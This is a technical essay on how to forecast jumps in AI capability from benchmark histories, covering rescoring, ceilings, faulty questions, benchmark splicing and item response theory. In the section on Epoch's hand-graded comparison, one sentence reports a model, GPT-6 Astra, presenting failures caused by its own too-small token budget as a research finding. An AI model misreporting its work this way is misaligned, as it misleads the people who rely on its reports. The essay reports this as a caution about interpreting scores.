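Developers start training from random numbers, so the same recipe can produce a model with or without a particular skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers longer than any they had seen in training, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful models mostly rose gradually.

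A continuous error measure still showed two groups, as did a test with a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Zhao and colleagues reset its last layers to random values and retrained it 80 times. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training data, some copies scored near 0% on MMLU and others at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Much of this difference came from learning to answer in the required format rather than learning the subjects. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar sudden changes during training in small Pythia models, with ten seeds for each size. These changes occurred when a model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to.

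Luck in training can produce a real jump in capability. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test if it learns a skill and zero if it doesn't, and the chance of learning the skill rises from 40% for one release to 50% for the next. Averaged over many training runs, the score would rise only from 24% to 30%. But a developer trains only one model for each release, so the recorded score has a $0.6\times0.5=30\%$ chance of jumping from zero to 60% and a 20% chance of dropping from 60% to zero.

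Rescoring should not remove a jump of this kind, because the newer model has a skill that the older one lacks. On a benchmark that covers many separate skills, good and bad luck would mostly cancel. Training dozens of copies of a frontier model is too expensive, so the evidence comes from small models, and the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

### Training on the test task

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on similar tasks, without using any of the benchmark's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. When the researchers gave every model the same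 extra training on similar tasks, the difference disappeared.

A gain of 7 points centred on 50% is 0.28 log-odds, about the average gain per release in the invented example. A gain of 19 points centred on 50% is 0.77 log-odds, almost large enough to count as a jump. A developer that adds this kind of practice between two releases could create an apparent jump, even if the new model has no more knowledge than the old one.

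Practice also lowered the amount of training computation at which the ability seemed to emerge. Without extra training, older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about $10^{22}$ training operations. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about $6\times10^{20}$, roughly a seventeenth as many. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of training computation then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) trains weak models on a task and uses the same kind of shift to predict when stronger models will manage it without such training.

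The jump on MMLU remained under the Brier score but shrank when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the question format. They used cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities of the answers' full text instead of asking the model to choose a letter. Accuracy then rose more smoothly, and the newer models' advantage nearly vanished, because much of it had come from skill at multiple-choice tests.

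### Choosing what to forecast

For some forecasts, the pass-or-fail result is the right thing to predict. A program with one wrong line may be useless, and an attack that needs 30 successful steps does not cause the intended harm if it stops at the 29th. If a model's success rate on such tasks goes from 4% to 55%, users experience a real and abrupt change, even if the model's reliability at each step improved smoothly.

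Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) make the same point about pretraining loss in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*: "the quantity we ultimately care about is downstream performance, not loss". Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues add that loss is hard to translate into effects on jobs or harm to society. A smooth proxy such as loss is useful only if it helps predict outcomes like these.

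The forecaster should therefore first write down the quantity being forecast. For a forecast of underlying capability, the noise distribution should come from a continuous score, and steps created by the grading should not count as jumps. Those steps do count in a forecast of the share of whole tasks that a model can complete, but it is still usually better to fit the distribution on the continuous scale and apply the scoring rule afterwards, because the effect of a given gain on that share depends on the starting point.

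Suppose the invented developer's latest model gets 95% of steps right, so it completes 21% of the 30-step tasks. An average gain of 0.30 in the log-odds of getting a step right would raise the completion rate to 32%, and a gain of 0.80 would raise it to 50%. For a model that starts with 99% of steps right and 74% of tasks completed, the same two gains would raise the completion rate to 80% and 87%. A distribution fitted directly to changes in the completion rate would mix these cases, even though the same gain in log-odds changes the rate by different amounts in each.

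### Rescoring old results

If the models' original answers still exist, the forecaster can often replace an all-or-nothing grade with partial credit. Depending on the task, this might be the share of correct steps, the share of software tests passed or the edit distance from the right answer. The partial score should measure progress towards the goal, because a program can pass nine easy tests and still lack the one difficult part that makes it useful.

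Partial credit can also reduce noise. On the 30-step benchmark, the first recorded gain of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.30. If a grader can check all 12,000 steps separately and the steps are independent, the same models show a gain of 0.30 with a standard error of about 0.05. If errors tend to occur together, the reduction in noise would be smaller.

If the forecaster can run the models and see their token probabilities, a second option is to calculate the probability of a reference answer:

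$$\log P(\text{answer})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(\text{token}_t\mid\text{question and earlier tokens})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing the sum by $T$ makes answers of different lengths easier to compare. For multiple choice, a better measure is the margin

$$m=\log P(\text{correct option})-\log P(\text{most probable wrong option})$$

Accuracy counts the question as right when the margin $m$ is above zero. The margin also shows how close the model was, and it does not improve just because every option becomes more probable.

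The margin between the correct option and the wrong ones may still be irregular. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely each question's score followed training computation on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When the score was the log-probability of the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When it was that answer's probability relative to the listed options, the share fell to 40%. Most of the smoothness was lost before any pass-or-fail grading, because the probabilities of the wrong options moved unpredictably. Using the Brier score recovered little of that smoothness.

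For models that reason before they answer, the probability of a short reference answer does not capture most of the reasoning. Patel and colleagues instead measured how well 18 reasoning models predicted the last 1,000 tokens of expert solutions, which worked better than using the whole solution. The best combinations of these measures had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. Rank correlation compares only order, so this result does not show that the combined measures capture the size of a jump correctly.

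After rescoring, the forecaster can compare the jump on both scales by dividing each gain by the median gain in the same series. In the 30-step example, the first gain is 1.7 times the median under pass-or-fail scoring and equal to the median when the grader scores each step. This ratio is more useful here than the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues took from BIG-Bench, which divides the range of scores by the typical change between consecutive scores. A long series of equal gains would have a high emergence score despite having no jump.

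*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter test. The forecaster fits the continuous score using only models from before the jump, predicts when the pass-or-fail score should rise, and compares the prediction with what happened. A correct prediction suggests that the scoring rule produced the jump. If the continuous score jumps too, something else caused it, perhaps the model's capability, its practice at that type of test or a change in protocol.

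When only total scores are available, the forecaster can run the analysis once with log-odds and once with $-\ln(-\ln a)$. If the chance of a jump differs greatly between the two, we can't tell from the data how much of it comes from the scoring rule.

### Choosing a metric after seeing the data

A metric can be smooth because it is insensitive to the change in question, so a smooth trend alone is a poor reason to choose one rescored version over another. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found that averaging the loss over all examples hid many sudden improvements on particular groups of examples. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures of a model's output changed abruptly during training while the loss fell smoothly. For instance, the average length of correctly written words rose from about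 1.5 to 2.5 characters. A forecaster who looked only at the loss in these cases would have underestimated how often jumps occur.

A metric can also look smooth by luck. Suppose there are 20 recorded gains on each of ten metrics, all with the same true standard deviation. Each estimated standard deviation will typically differ from the true value by about 16% by chance. If the metrics' errors are independent, the smallest of the ten estimates will be about a quarter too low on average. In the original invented benchmark, this would lower the estimate from 0.17 to 0.13. Under a normal curve, the estimated chance of a gain of at least 0.80 would then fall from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 17,000. Metrics calculated from the same answers have related errors, so the effect will usually be smaller.

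Patel and colleagues measured a similar effect of hindsight among 80 candidate metrics for ranking models. When they chose the best single metric using all six benchmarks, its average correlation with benchmark scores was 0.62. When they chose it using four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, the average was 0.54. For combinations of three metrics, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.78.

The safest course is to choose the continuous metric before looking at the gains, and to choose it because it measures the quantity being forecast. A forecaster who already knows the history can choose the metric using one developer's models and fit the distribution to another's. Either way, the forecaster should publish the estimate from the original score beside the rescored one and say how many other metrics they tried.

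## Ceilings, averages and replaced benchmarks that hide jumps

Pass-or-fail scoring can make steady progress look like a jump. Near the top of a benchmark, a real jump can look like a minor improvement. Suppose that 3% of the invented benchmark's questions, 12 out of 400, are wrongly keyed, meaning that the answer key lists a wrong answer as the right one. A model that solves such a question loses the point. If wrong answers rarely match the faulty key, the expected score is

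$$s=\frac{0.97}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $x$ is the model's log-odds of solving a question. The table follows a gain of one unit of log-odds, which is more than three times the developer's average gain and above the 0.80 threshold for a jump.

| True log-odds, before and after | Expected score, before and after | Gain in points | Gain in standard errors of the difference | Gain in log-odds of the score |
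|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 48.5%, 70.9% | 22.4 | 6.6 | 0.95 |
| 3, 4 | 92.4%, 95.3% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.50 |
| 4, 5 | 95.3%, 96.4% | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.27 |

The standard errors come from the binomial formula, which treats losses on the 12 faulty questions as random. A model loses those points on every run, so the run-to-run noise is smaller than the formula implies, and the gain from 3 to 4 is about 2.3 of the smaller standard errors. A careful tester could detect an improvement, but it would not look like a jump.

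The last column shows that converting scores to log-odds doesn't solve the problem, because the usual conversion assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If the highest attainable score is $c$ and pure guessing earns $g$, the right conversion is

$$x=\ln\frac{s-g}{c-s}$$

This works only if the forecaster knows $c$ very accurately. Here is the gain that the formula gives for the rise from 92.4% to 95.3%, with $g$ at zero:

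| Assumed highest attainable score | Estimated gain in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 98% | 0.74 |
| 97% (correct) | 1.00 |
| 96% | 1.61 |

An assumed maximum one point too high hides the jump, and one point too low makes it look 60% larger.

### Scores at the ceiling and at the floor

If a model solves all 388 sound questions, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 99.2%, or about 4.9 in log-odds. The score sets no upper limit. A model with log-odds of 8 would get a perfect score 88% of the time and a model at 12 almost always, so a perfect score barely distinguishes them. For a forecaster, a perfect score therefore gives only an approximate lower bound on capability, because a slightly weaker model can get one by luck.

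When several releases in a row reach a benchmark's ceiling, the recorded gains between them are close to zero. The true gains are missing data, and a forecaster who enters them as zeros will underestimate the average gain. For the invented developer, whose recorded gains average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.17, the zeros would also increase the standard deviation unless they made up more than about two-thirds of the entries. Ceilings also cut off the upper tail of the distribution of gains, which contains the jumps.

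Frontier models now reach such ceilings on difficult tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 100% on ExploitBench and 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a set of advanced maths problems. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, counts 43 problems in the revised Tier 4, so 98% matches 42 correct answers. If we treat these as equally hard problems from a single run, the Beta method puts the true success rate between 88% and 99.4%. In log-odds that is 2.0 to 5.2, a range more than ten times the invented developer's average gain.

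A floor hides gains among weak models in the same way. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25% on average. A model whose log-odds of knowing an answer rise from −4 to −3 improves its expected score from 26.3% to 28.6%. On a 400-question test, that gain is only 0.7 times the standard error of the difference. A score at the floor therefore gives little more than an upper bound on capability.

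Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept, have recently risen from near zero. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent at the benchmark's release completed 2.5% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 later completed 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%. The second increase is larger than the first in percentage points (7.5 against 5.8) but smaller in log-odds (0.73 against 1.26). The log-odds at 2.5% are the least certain, because a few more or fewer completed projects would change them considerably. The later models also had stronger scaffolds, which may explain part of the rise.

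Epoch AI has a rule that guards against both problems. It calculates a model's index for a single field, such as maths, only if the model has normalised scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. On a logistic curve, those limits are at about −2.9 and +2.9 log-odds.

### Faulty questions and the attainable maximum

The estimate that faulty problems limit a fair score on SWE-bench Verified to about 84% comes from a partial audit. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examined the 138 of 500 problems (27.6%) that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions, which makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark.

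Before the audit, the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. This is a gain of 0.35 on the ordinary log-odds scale, which assumes a maximum score of 100%. If the maximum is 83.6%, the gain is 1.25, so progress may have been rapid despite the apparent slowdown.

However, later models scored above this supposed maximum. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% and describes the result as independently confirmed. That score means 475 problems passed. Only about 418 are free of the faults OpenAI found, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have remembered the published fixes or guessed the unstated details that the tests check. Either way, the formula fails because $c-s$ is negative and has no logarithm. If question-level results exist, the forecaster should drop the faulty problems and rescore every model on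 the rest.

OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, so it was likely to find tests that are too strict and to miss tests that accept wrong solutions. Correcting only the overly strict tests raises the estimate of every model's ability.

Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a method for finding faulty questions from the pattern of many models' answers. A question is suspicious if, for example, strong models miss it as often as weak ones. A language model reviews the suspicious questions before human experts check them. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the most suspicious questions turned out to be faulty. Earlier research had put the error rate of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, as high as 5%, which would limit the highest attainable score to about 95%. A forecaster should still read each flagged question to confirm that it is faulty, since removing questions simply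 because strong models miss them would automatically raise those models' scores.

Auditing a benchmark can repair an old break in its score history but also create a new one. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news summary, reports that Epoch AI's corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch corrected about 135 of the 350 problems and dropped 12, which fits the 42% figure. Anyone who joined the old scores to the new ones would record a gain even for an unchanged model. Epoch avoided this for some notable models by publishing their scores on the revised version.

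Epoch has since begun to audit other organisations' benchmarks in a project called Benchmark Reviews, announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October (Stewart, 2026). Later that month, *The Epoch Brief* reported four new verdicts, one "Verified" and three "Flawed" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Another four benchmarks had too little published information for a verdict.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and judged nearly half of them saturated. They call a benchmark saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level observed, and stagnant when the best models are indistinguishable at a lower level. Flat scores on a stagnant benchmark may mean that models have stopped improving at that task, and a new kind of model may raise the scores again.

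Their index of saturation compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$S=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}_{\Delta}}$$

Here $\text{SE}_{\Delta}$ is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if a benchmark with $n$ questions had only $\sqrt n$ of them, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. The index is near 1 when the top five scores are too close to tell apart.

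That choice has a large effect. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth best scores 90%. With $\sqrt{400}=20$ effective questions, the index is 0.70, at the border between moderate and high saturation. With all 400 questions, it is below 0.001, because the two models are easy to tell apart. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change to their data, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). Their finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is therefore more reliable than their count of saturated benchmarks.

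They also found that keeping test questions private did not delay saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts lasted better, though differences in age may explain part of that. The index depends mainly on the gap between models, so a forecaster also needs to look at the scores themselves to tell a ceiling from stagnation.

### Averages that dilute a jump

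A benchmark that combines many skills can hide a jump in one of them, even when scores are far from the ceiling. If the benchmark gives equal weight to $k$ skills, a jump of size $J$ in one skill raises the overall score by only $J/k$.

Suppose the invented developer's models take ten benchmarks like the original one, each testing a different skill, and one release makes an extra gain of 1.0 log-odds on one of them. Recorded gains on that benchmark have a standard deviation of 0.17, so the extra gain is 5.8 standard deviations. It raises the average of all ten by only 0.10. If gains in the ten skills are independent, the average gain has a standard deviation of 0.055, so the increase is 1.8 standard deviations. If all ten skills share the same true gain at each release, averaging reduces only the measurement noise. The standard deviation is then 0.11, and the increase is less than one standard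 deviation.

Looking at each of the ten skills separately makes such a jump visible, but it also makes it more likely that at least one skill will show a false jump by chance. The forecaster should therefore decide in advance which skills matter to the forecast.

The ECI gives more weight than a simple average does to the benchmarks that carry the most information, but it still assigns each model a single number. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low score despite being very capable in its field. For example, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164, while Astra set a record of 170 in maths. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, Fable's software lead equals about two and a half months of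 progress.

By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart were reporting general scores of 169 for GPT-6 Astra and 166 for Fable 5.1. Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change after the model's release. A history should take all its values from the same fit, because this revision alone is larger than many gains between releases.

### Epoch's hand-graded comparison

Two models can also have nearly equal index scores but perform very differently on practical work. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the ECI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

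In an earlier round in October, six models each made one attempt at 11 tasks without human help. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee would get. The score was the share of requirements on Epoch's list that the work met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%.

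The November gap suggests the index misses skills that matter in practical work, but the gap's exact size is uncertain. Suppose the later round also had 11 tasks and a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each model's average then has a standard error of about 6 points. The difference between two models has a standard error of about 8.5 points if their task scores are uncorrelated, or about 6 if the correlation is 0.5. A 17-point gap would be two to three standard errors.

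Between the two rounds, the score for Anthropic's newest model rose from 65% to 82%, while the score for OpenAI's stayed at 65%. This would be a large step for Anthropic only if the tasks and the graders' standards stayed the same.

The percentages are also hard to translate into capability because, as Hong and colleagues warn, a model may be meeting the easier requirements. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so small that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

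Epoch also removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Removing solved tasks keeps a benchmark away from its ceiling, but it lowers later scores. If a model scores 100% on one task and averages 65% on 11 others, dropping the solved task lowers its average from 68% to 65%, which would hide an improvement of the same size.

### Joining an old benchmark to its replacement

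Developers often move to a harder benchmark when the old one saturates. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the company had encouraged others to switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, where the top pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is a gain of 2.6 log-odds, compared with 0.35 on the old benchmark in the six months before OpenAI abandoned it. The periods differ, and better scaffolds and copied solutions probably explain some of the rise on SWE-Bench Pro. Even so, the choice of benchmark clearly has a large effect on how fast progress appears.

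A forecaster who wants one continuous history has to splice the old and new benchmark series together. Joining the raw scores does not work, because a fall from 95% on an easy test to 50% on a hard one does not measure a change in capability. A common shortcut is to shift the new series until its trend line meets the old one, but this can completely remove a jump.

Suppose the invented developer's last model on the old benchmark has a true log-odds of 3.0 and its next release has 4.5, a jump of 1.5. The developer tests the new release only on a replacement benchmark that is 3.0 units harder, where it scores 82%. If the forecaster assumes that the release made an average gain of 0.30 and shifts the new series to fit, the forecast misses the other 1.2 units of the jump and underestimates the difference in difficulty by the same amount. If the older model were also run on the replacement, it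 would score about 50%, and the measured gain would be 1.5 with a standard error of about 0.16.

A splice can also create a false jump. If four releases pass between the last useful score on the old benchmark and the first on the new one, their combined gain is about 1.2. That would exceed the 0.80 threshold if entered as a single gain, even though each release's own gain was ordinary.

### How many shared systems a link needs

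A sound splice of two benchmark versions uses models tested on both. Costa regressed these models' new scores on their old ones, as in the test for a protocol change. Costa also calculated the statistical power of these small samples, meaning the chance of detecting that the slope differs from one if the true slope equals the estimate.

| Link | Shared systems | Scale | Slope | 95% interval | Power | Systems needed to detect a 10% departure |
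|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 | 7 | Logarithm | 1.206 | 1.021 to 1.390 | 63% | 31 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | 6 | Log-odds | 0.976 | 0.793 to 1.159 | 6% | 23 |

The METR slope matters for large gains. A model with four times its predecessor's time horizon under the old version would have about 5.3 times under the new one, or 4.1 to 6.9 times across the slope's interval. When Costa left out one model at a time, the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single model accounts for the larger gains under the new version.

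The MMLU slope is close to one, but that is weak evidence that the two tests share a scale. Within the slope's interval, a true gain of 0.80 log-odds could appear as anything from 0.63 to 0.93 on the new test, which could put it on either side of the threshold for a jump. With other link functions, the slope was 1.043 (probit, which resembles the logistic) and 1.984 (the logarithm of the score).

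Both estimates also treat the old scores as exact. Random error in them pulls the slope towards zero:

$$E[\hat\beta]\approx\beta\,\frac{\text{Var}(x)}{\text{Var}(x)+\sigma_x^2}$$

where $\text{Var}(x)$ is the variance of the true old scores across systems and $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of their errors. If error made up a tenth of the total variance, the METR slope of 1.206 would imply a true slope of about 1.34. Shared tasks complicate this, since an error common to both versions pushes the estimate upwards. Costa recommends an errors-in-variables model, a regression that allows for error in both sets of scores.

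Costa's estimate of 23 to 31 systems assumes the same noise and the same spread of old scores as in these two samples. The spread is worth improving first, because the standard error of the slope is roughly

$$\text{SE}(\hat\beta)\approx\frac{\sigma_{\text{res}}}{s_x\sqrt n}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{res}}$ is the scatter around the fitted line, $s_x$ is the standard deviation of the old scores and $n$ is the number of systems. Doubling the spread therefore reduces the standard error as much as quadrupling the number of systems. With twice the spread, about eight to ten systems would be enough to detect a 10% departure four times out of five.

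Ceilings and floors limit that spread, because a shared system is useful only if it scores between about 5% and 95% on both tests. If the invented replacement is 3 log-odds harder than the old benchmark, the usable range is about 2.9 log-odds wide, or ten average releases. If it is 5 log-odds harder, the range is only 0.9 log-odds, or three releases. Benchmark makers should therefore introduce a replacement before the old test saturates, and run older and weaker models on it as well as the newest ones.

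If too few systems have taken both the old and new benchmarks, the safest method is to calculate gains within each benchmark and leave out the gain across the switch. This avoids making up a difference in difficulty, but it also omits any jump that happened at the switch, so the forecaster should report that a gain is missing and how large it could have been.

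## Putting models and questions on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) can link dozens of benchmarks by estimating every model's capability and every question's difficulty together. This makes two models comparable even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

In the simplest version, the one-parameter model, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C-D)}}$$

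where $C$ is the model's capability and $D$ is the question's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The invented benchmark fits this formula exactly. Its 400 questions share one difficulty, and if we call that difficulty zero, capability is the log-odds used so far.

Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one, and the questions within each test are equally hard. Model A is then one unit above the easy test and one unit below the hard one, so the tests are two units apart. If model B takes only the hard test and scores 50%, it is one unit more capable than A and should score about 88% on the easy test.

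The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $\alpha$, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with capability:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

A model one unit above a question's difficulty has a 62% chance of success if the discrimination $\alpha$ is 0.5, 73% if it is 1 and 88% if it is 2. The curve is steepest where the chance of success is 50%, and its slope there is $\alpha/4$.

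The zero of this scale is arbitrary because only the difference $C-D$ enters the formula, so adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. The unit is arbitrary too, since doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every discrimination also leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore have to fix both by convention. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gave WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The ratio between two gains doesn't depend on the zero or the unit, so a forecaster can describe a jump as, say, three times the median gain, provided that the scale's intervals are meaningful.

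### How the spread of difficulty shapes a progress curve

A benchmark's score is the average chance of success over all its questions, so its progress curve depends on how the questions' difficulties are spread. The table gives expected scores on three tests whose questions all have a discrimination of 1. In the first, every question has a difficulty of 0. In the second, difficulties are spread evenly from −6 to 6. In the third, half the questions have a difficulty of −4 and half have a difficulty of 4.

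| Capability | All at 0 | Even from −6 to 6 | Half at −4, half at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| −4 | 2% | 18% | 25% |
| −2 | 12% | 33% | 44% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 67% | 56% |
| 4 | 98% | 82% | 75% |
| 6 | 100% | 94% | 94% |

Capability rises by a steady two units per row, equal to nearly seven average releases by the invented developer. When the questions are tightly bunched, the score rises steeply from 12% to 88% and barely changes before or after. When they are evenly spread, the score rises in a long, nearly straight line. With two clusters, it rises only from 44% to 56% over four units, then gains 19 points over the next two.

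A forecaster who had only the clustered test's scores would see a plateau followed by a surge. An average release adds about 0.5 points in the middle of the plateau and 3.8 points on the second slope. If the developer published a score only once every two units, the surge would look like a single jump. Converting the total score to log-odds doesn't help. An average release then adds 0.02 on the plateau and 0.20 on the slope, although its true gain is 0.30 in both places.

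Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a real example of how much curves differ in steepness. WeirdML, a coding test, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their discriminations are 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that would take two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

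### Error in capability units

Dividing a score's error by the slope of the logistic curve gives the error in log-odds, and the same method works for any progress curve. Let the expected score be $h(C)$, with slope $h'(C)$. A small change in capability $\Delta C$ changes the score by about $h'(C)\,\Delta C$. Turning this around gives

$$\text{SE}_C\approx\frac{\text{SE}_{\text{score}}}{h'(C)}$$

For $n$ equally hard questions, the slope is $\alpha p(1-p)$ and the score has the binomial standard error, so

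$$\text{SE}_C\approx\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{\alpha p(1-p)}=\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

For the invented benchmark, $n$ is 400 and $\alpha$ is 1.

| Expected score | Error in the score (points) | Slope of the curve | Error in capability (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.250 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 1.1 | 0.048 | 0.23 |
| 98% | 0.7 | 0.020 | 0.36 |

The error in percentage points shrinks as scores approach 100%, but the slope shrinks faster. The measured gain between a model at 95% and one at 98% has a standard error of 0.42, larger than the developer's average gain.

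Spreading question difficulties over a wider range makes a test less precise at one capability level but lets it measure models at other levels. If each of the three tests in the earlier table has 400 questions, the run-to-run error in capability is as follows.

| Capability | All at 0 | Even from −6 to 6 | Half at −4, half at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
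| 6 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The clustered test is least precise on its plateau, where half the questions are too easy for the model and the rest are too hard.

Statisticians express this idea with Fisher information, which measures how much one answer tells us about capability. For the two-parameter model it is $\alpha^2p(1-p)$, which is largest when the model has a 50% chance of success. Information adds up over independent questions, and the variance of an unbiased estimate of capability is at least one divided by the total information. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this rule to pick questions for each model, with data on 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions. From a new model's answers to 16 selected questions, the method predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below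 7 percentage points.

The errors on the ECI scale follow the same pattern. Epoch AI assumes that scores scatter around their predicted values with a standard deviation of $2\sigma_b\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $\sigma_b$ is the scatter on benchmark $b$ when the predicted score is 50%. Dividing by the slope gives the error in ECI points from one score:

$$\text{SE}_C\approx\frac{2\sigma_b}{\alpha_b\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

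Suppose that $\sigma_b$ is 5 percentage points on both ARC-AGI and WeirdML.

| Expected score | Error from ARC-AGI (ECI points) | Error from WeirdML (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| 98% | 3.4 | 8.9 |

The errors grow by the same factors as in the invented example, 2.3 and 3.6, because both noise formulas contain $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. An error of 8.9 points equals more than seven months of progress at the recent rate. A single score with that much error is too imprecise to place a model on the scale, and the ECI avoids relying on one by combining several.

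### How Epoch AI builds the index

*Rosetta Stone* applies the two-parameter curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It leaves out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because they do little to connect one test with another. It then fits all the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and recorded scores, with a mild penalty on large parameter values.

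The fit had 253 free parameters, about one for every five scores. Its mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical prediction missed by about 10 percentage points. Run-to-run noise on a benchmark of a few hundred questions is only 2 or 3 points, so most of the error must come from other sources, such as differences in protocol, specialised models and curves of the wrong shape. One known source is that the researchers kept only a model's highest score when it had several on a benchmark under different settings, which favours models tested more often.

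*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also warns that the newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are. Few models have done well on them, so nearly all their scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where difficulty is hard to estimate. If a forecaster kept the inflated estimate fixed, the first model to score well would seem to show a jump in capability. Refitting with the new score would correct part of the error.

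By mid-2026 the index covered 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model, which gives a probability distribution for every capability, difficulty and discrimination. The September forecast described at the start used resampled versions of the older fit, so its values should not be put in the same series as the new ones.

The Bayesian version treats each score as a draw from a beta distribution, which covers only values strictly between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI first moves scores of 0% and 100% to 0.1% and 99.9%. Each benchmark has its own $\sigma_b$, so results from a noisy benchmark count for less. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after adjustment for guessing and similar limits. The model's published ECI is the mean of its distribution, with a 90% interval.

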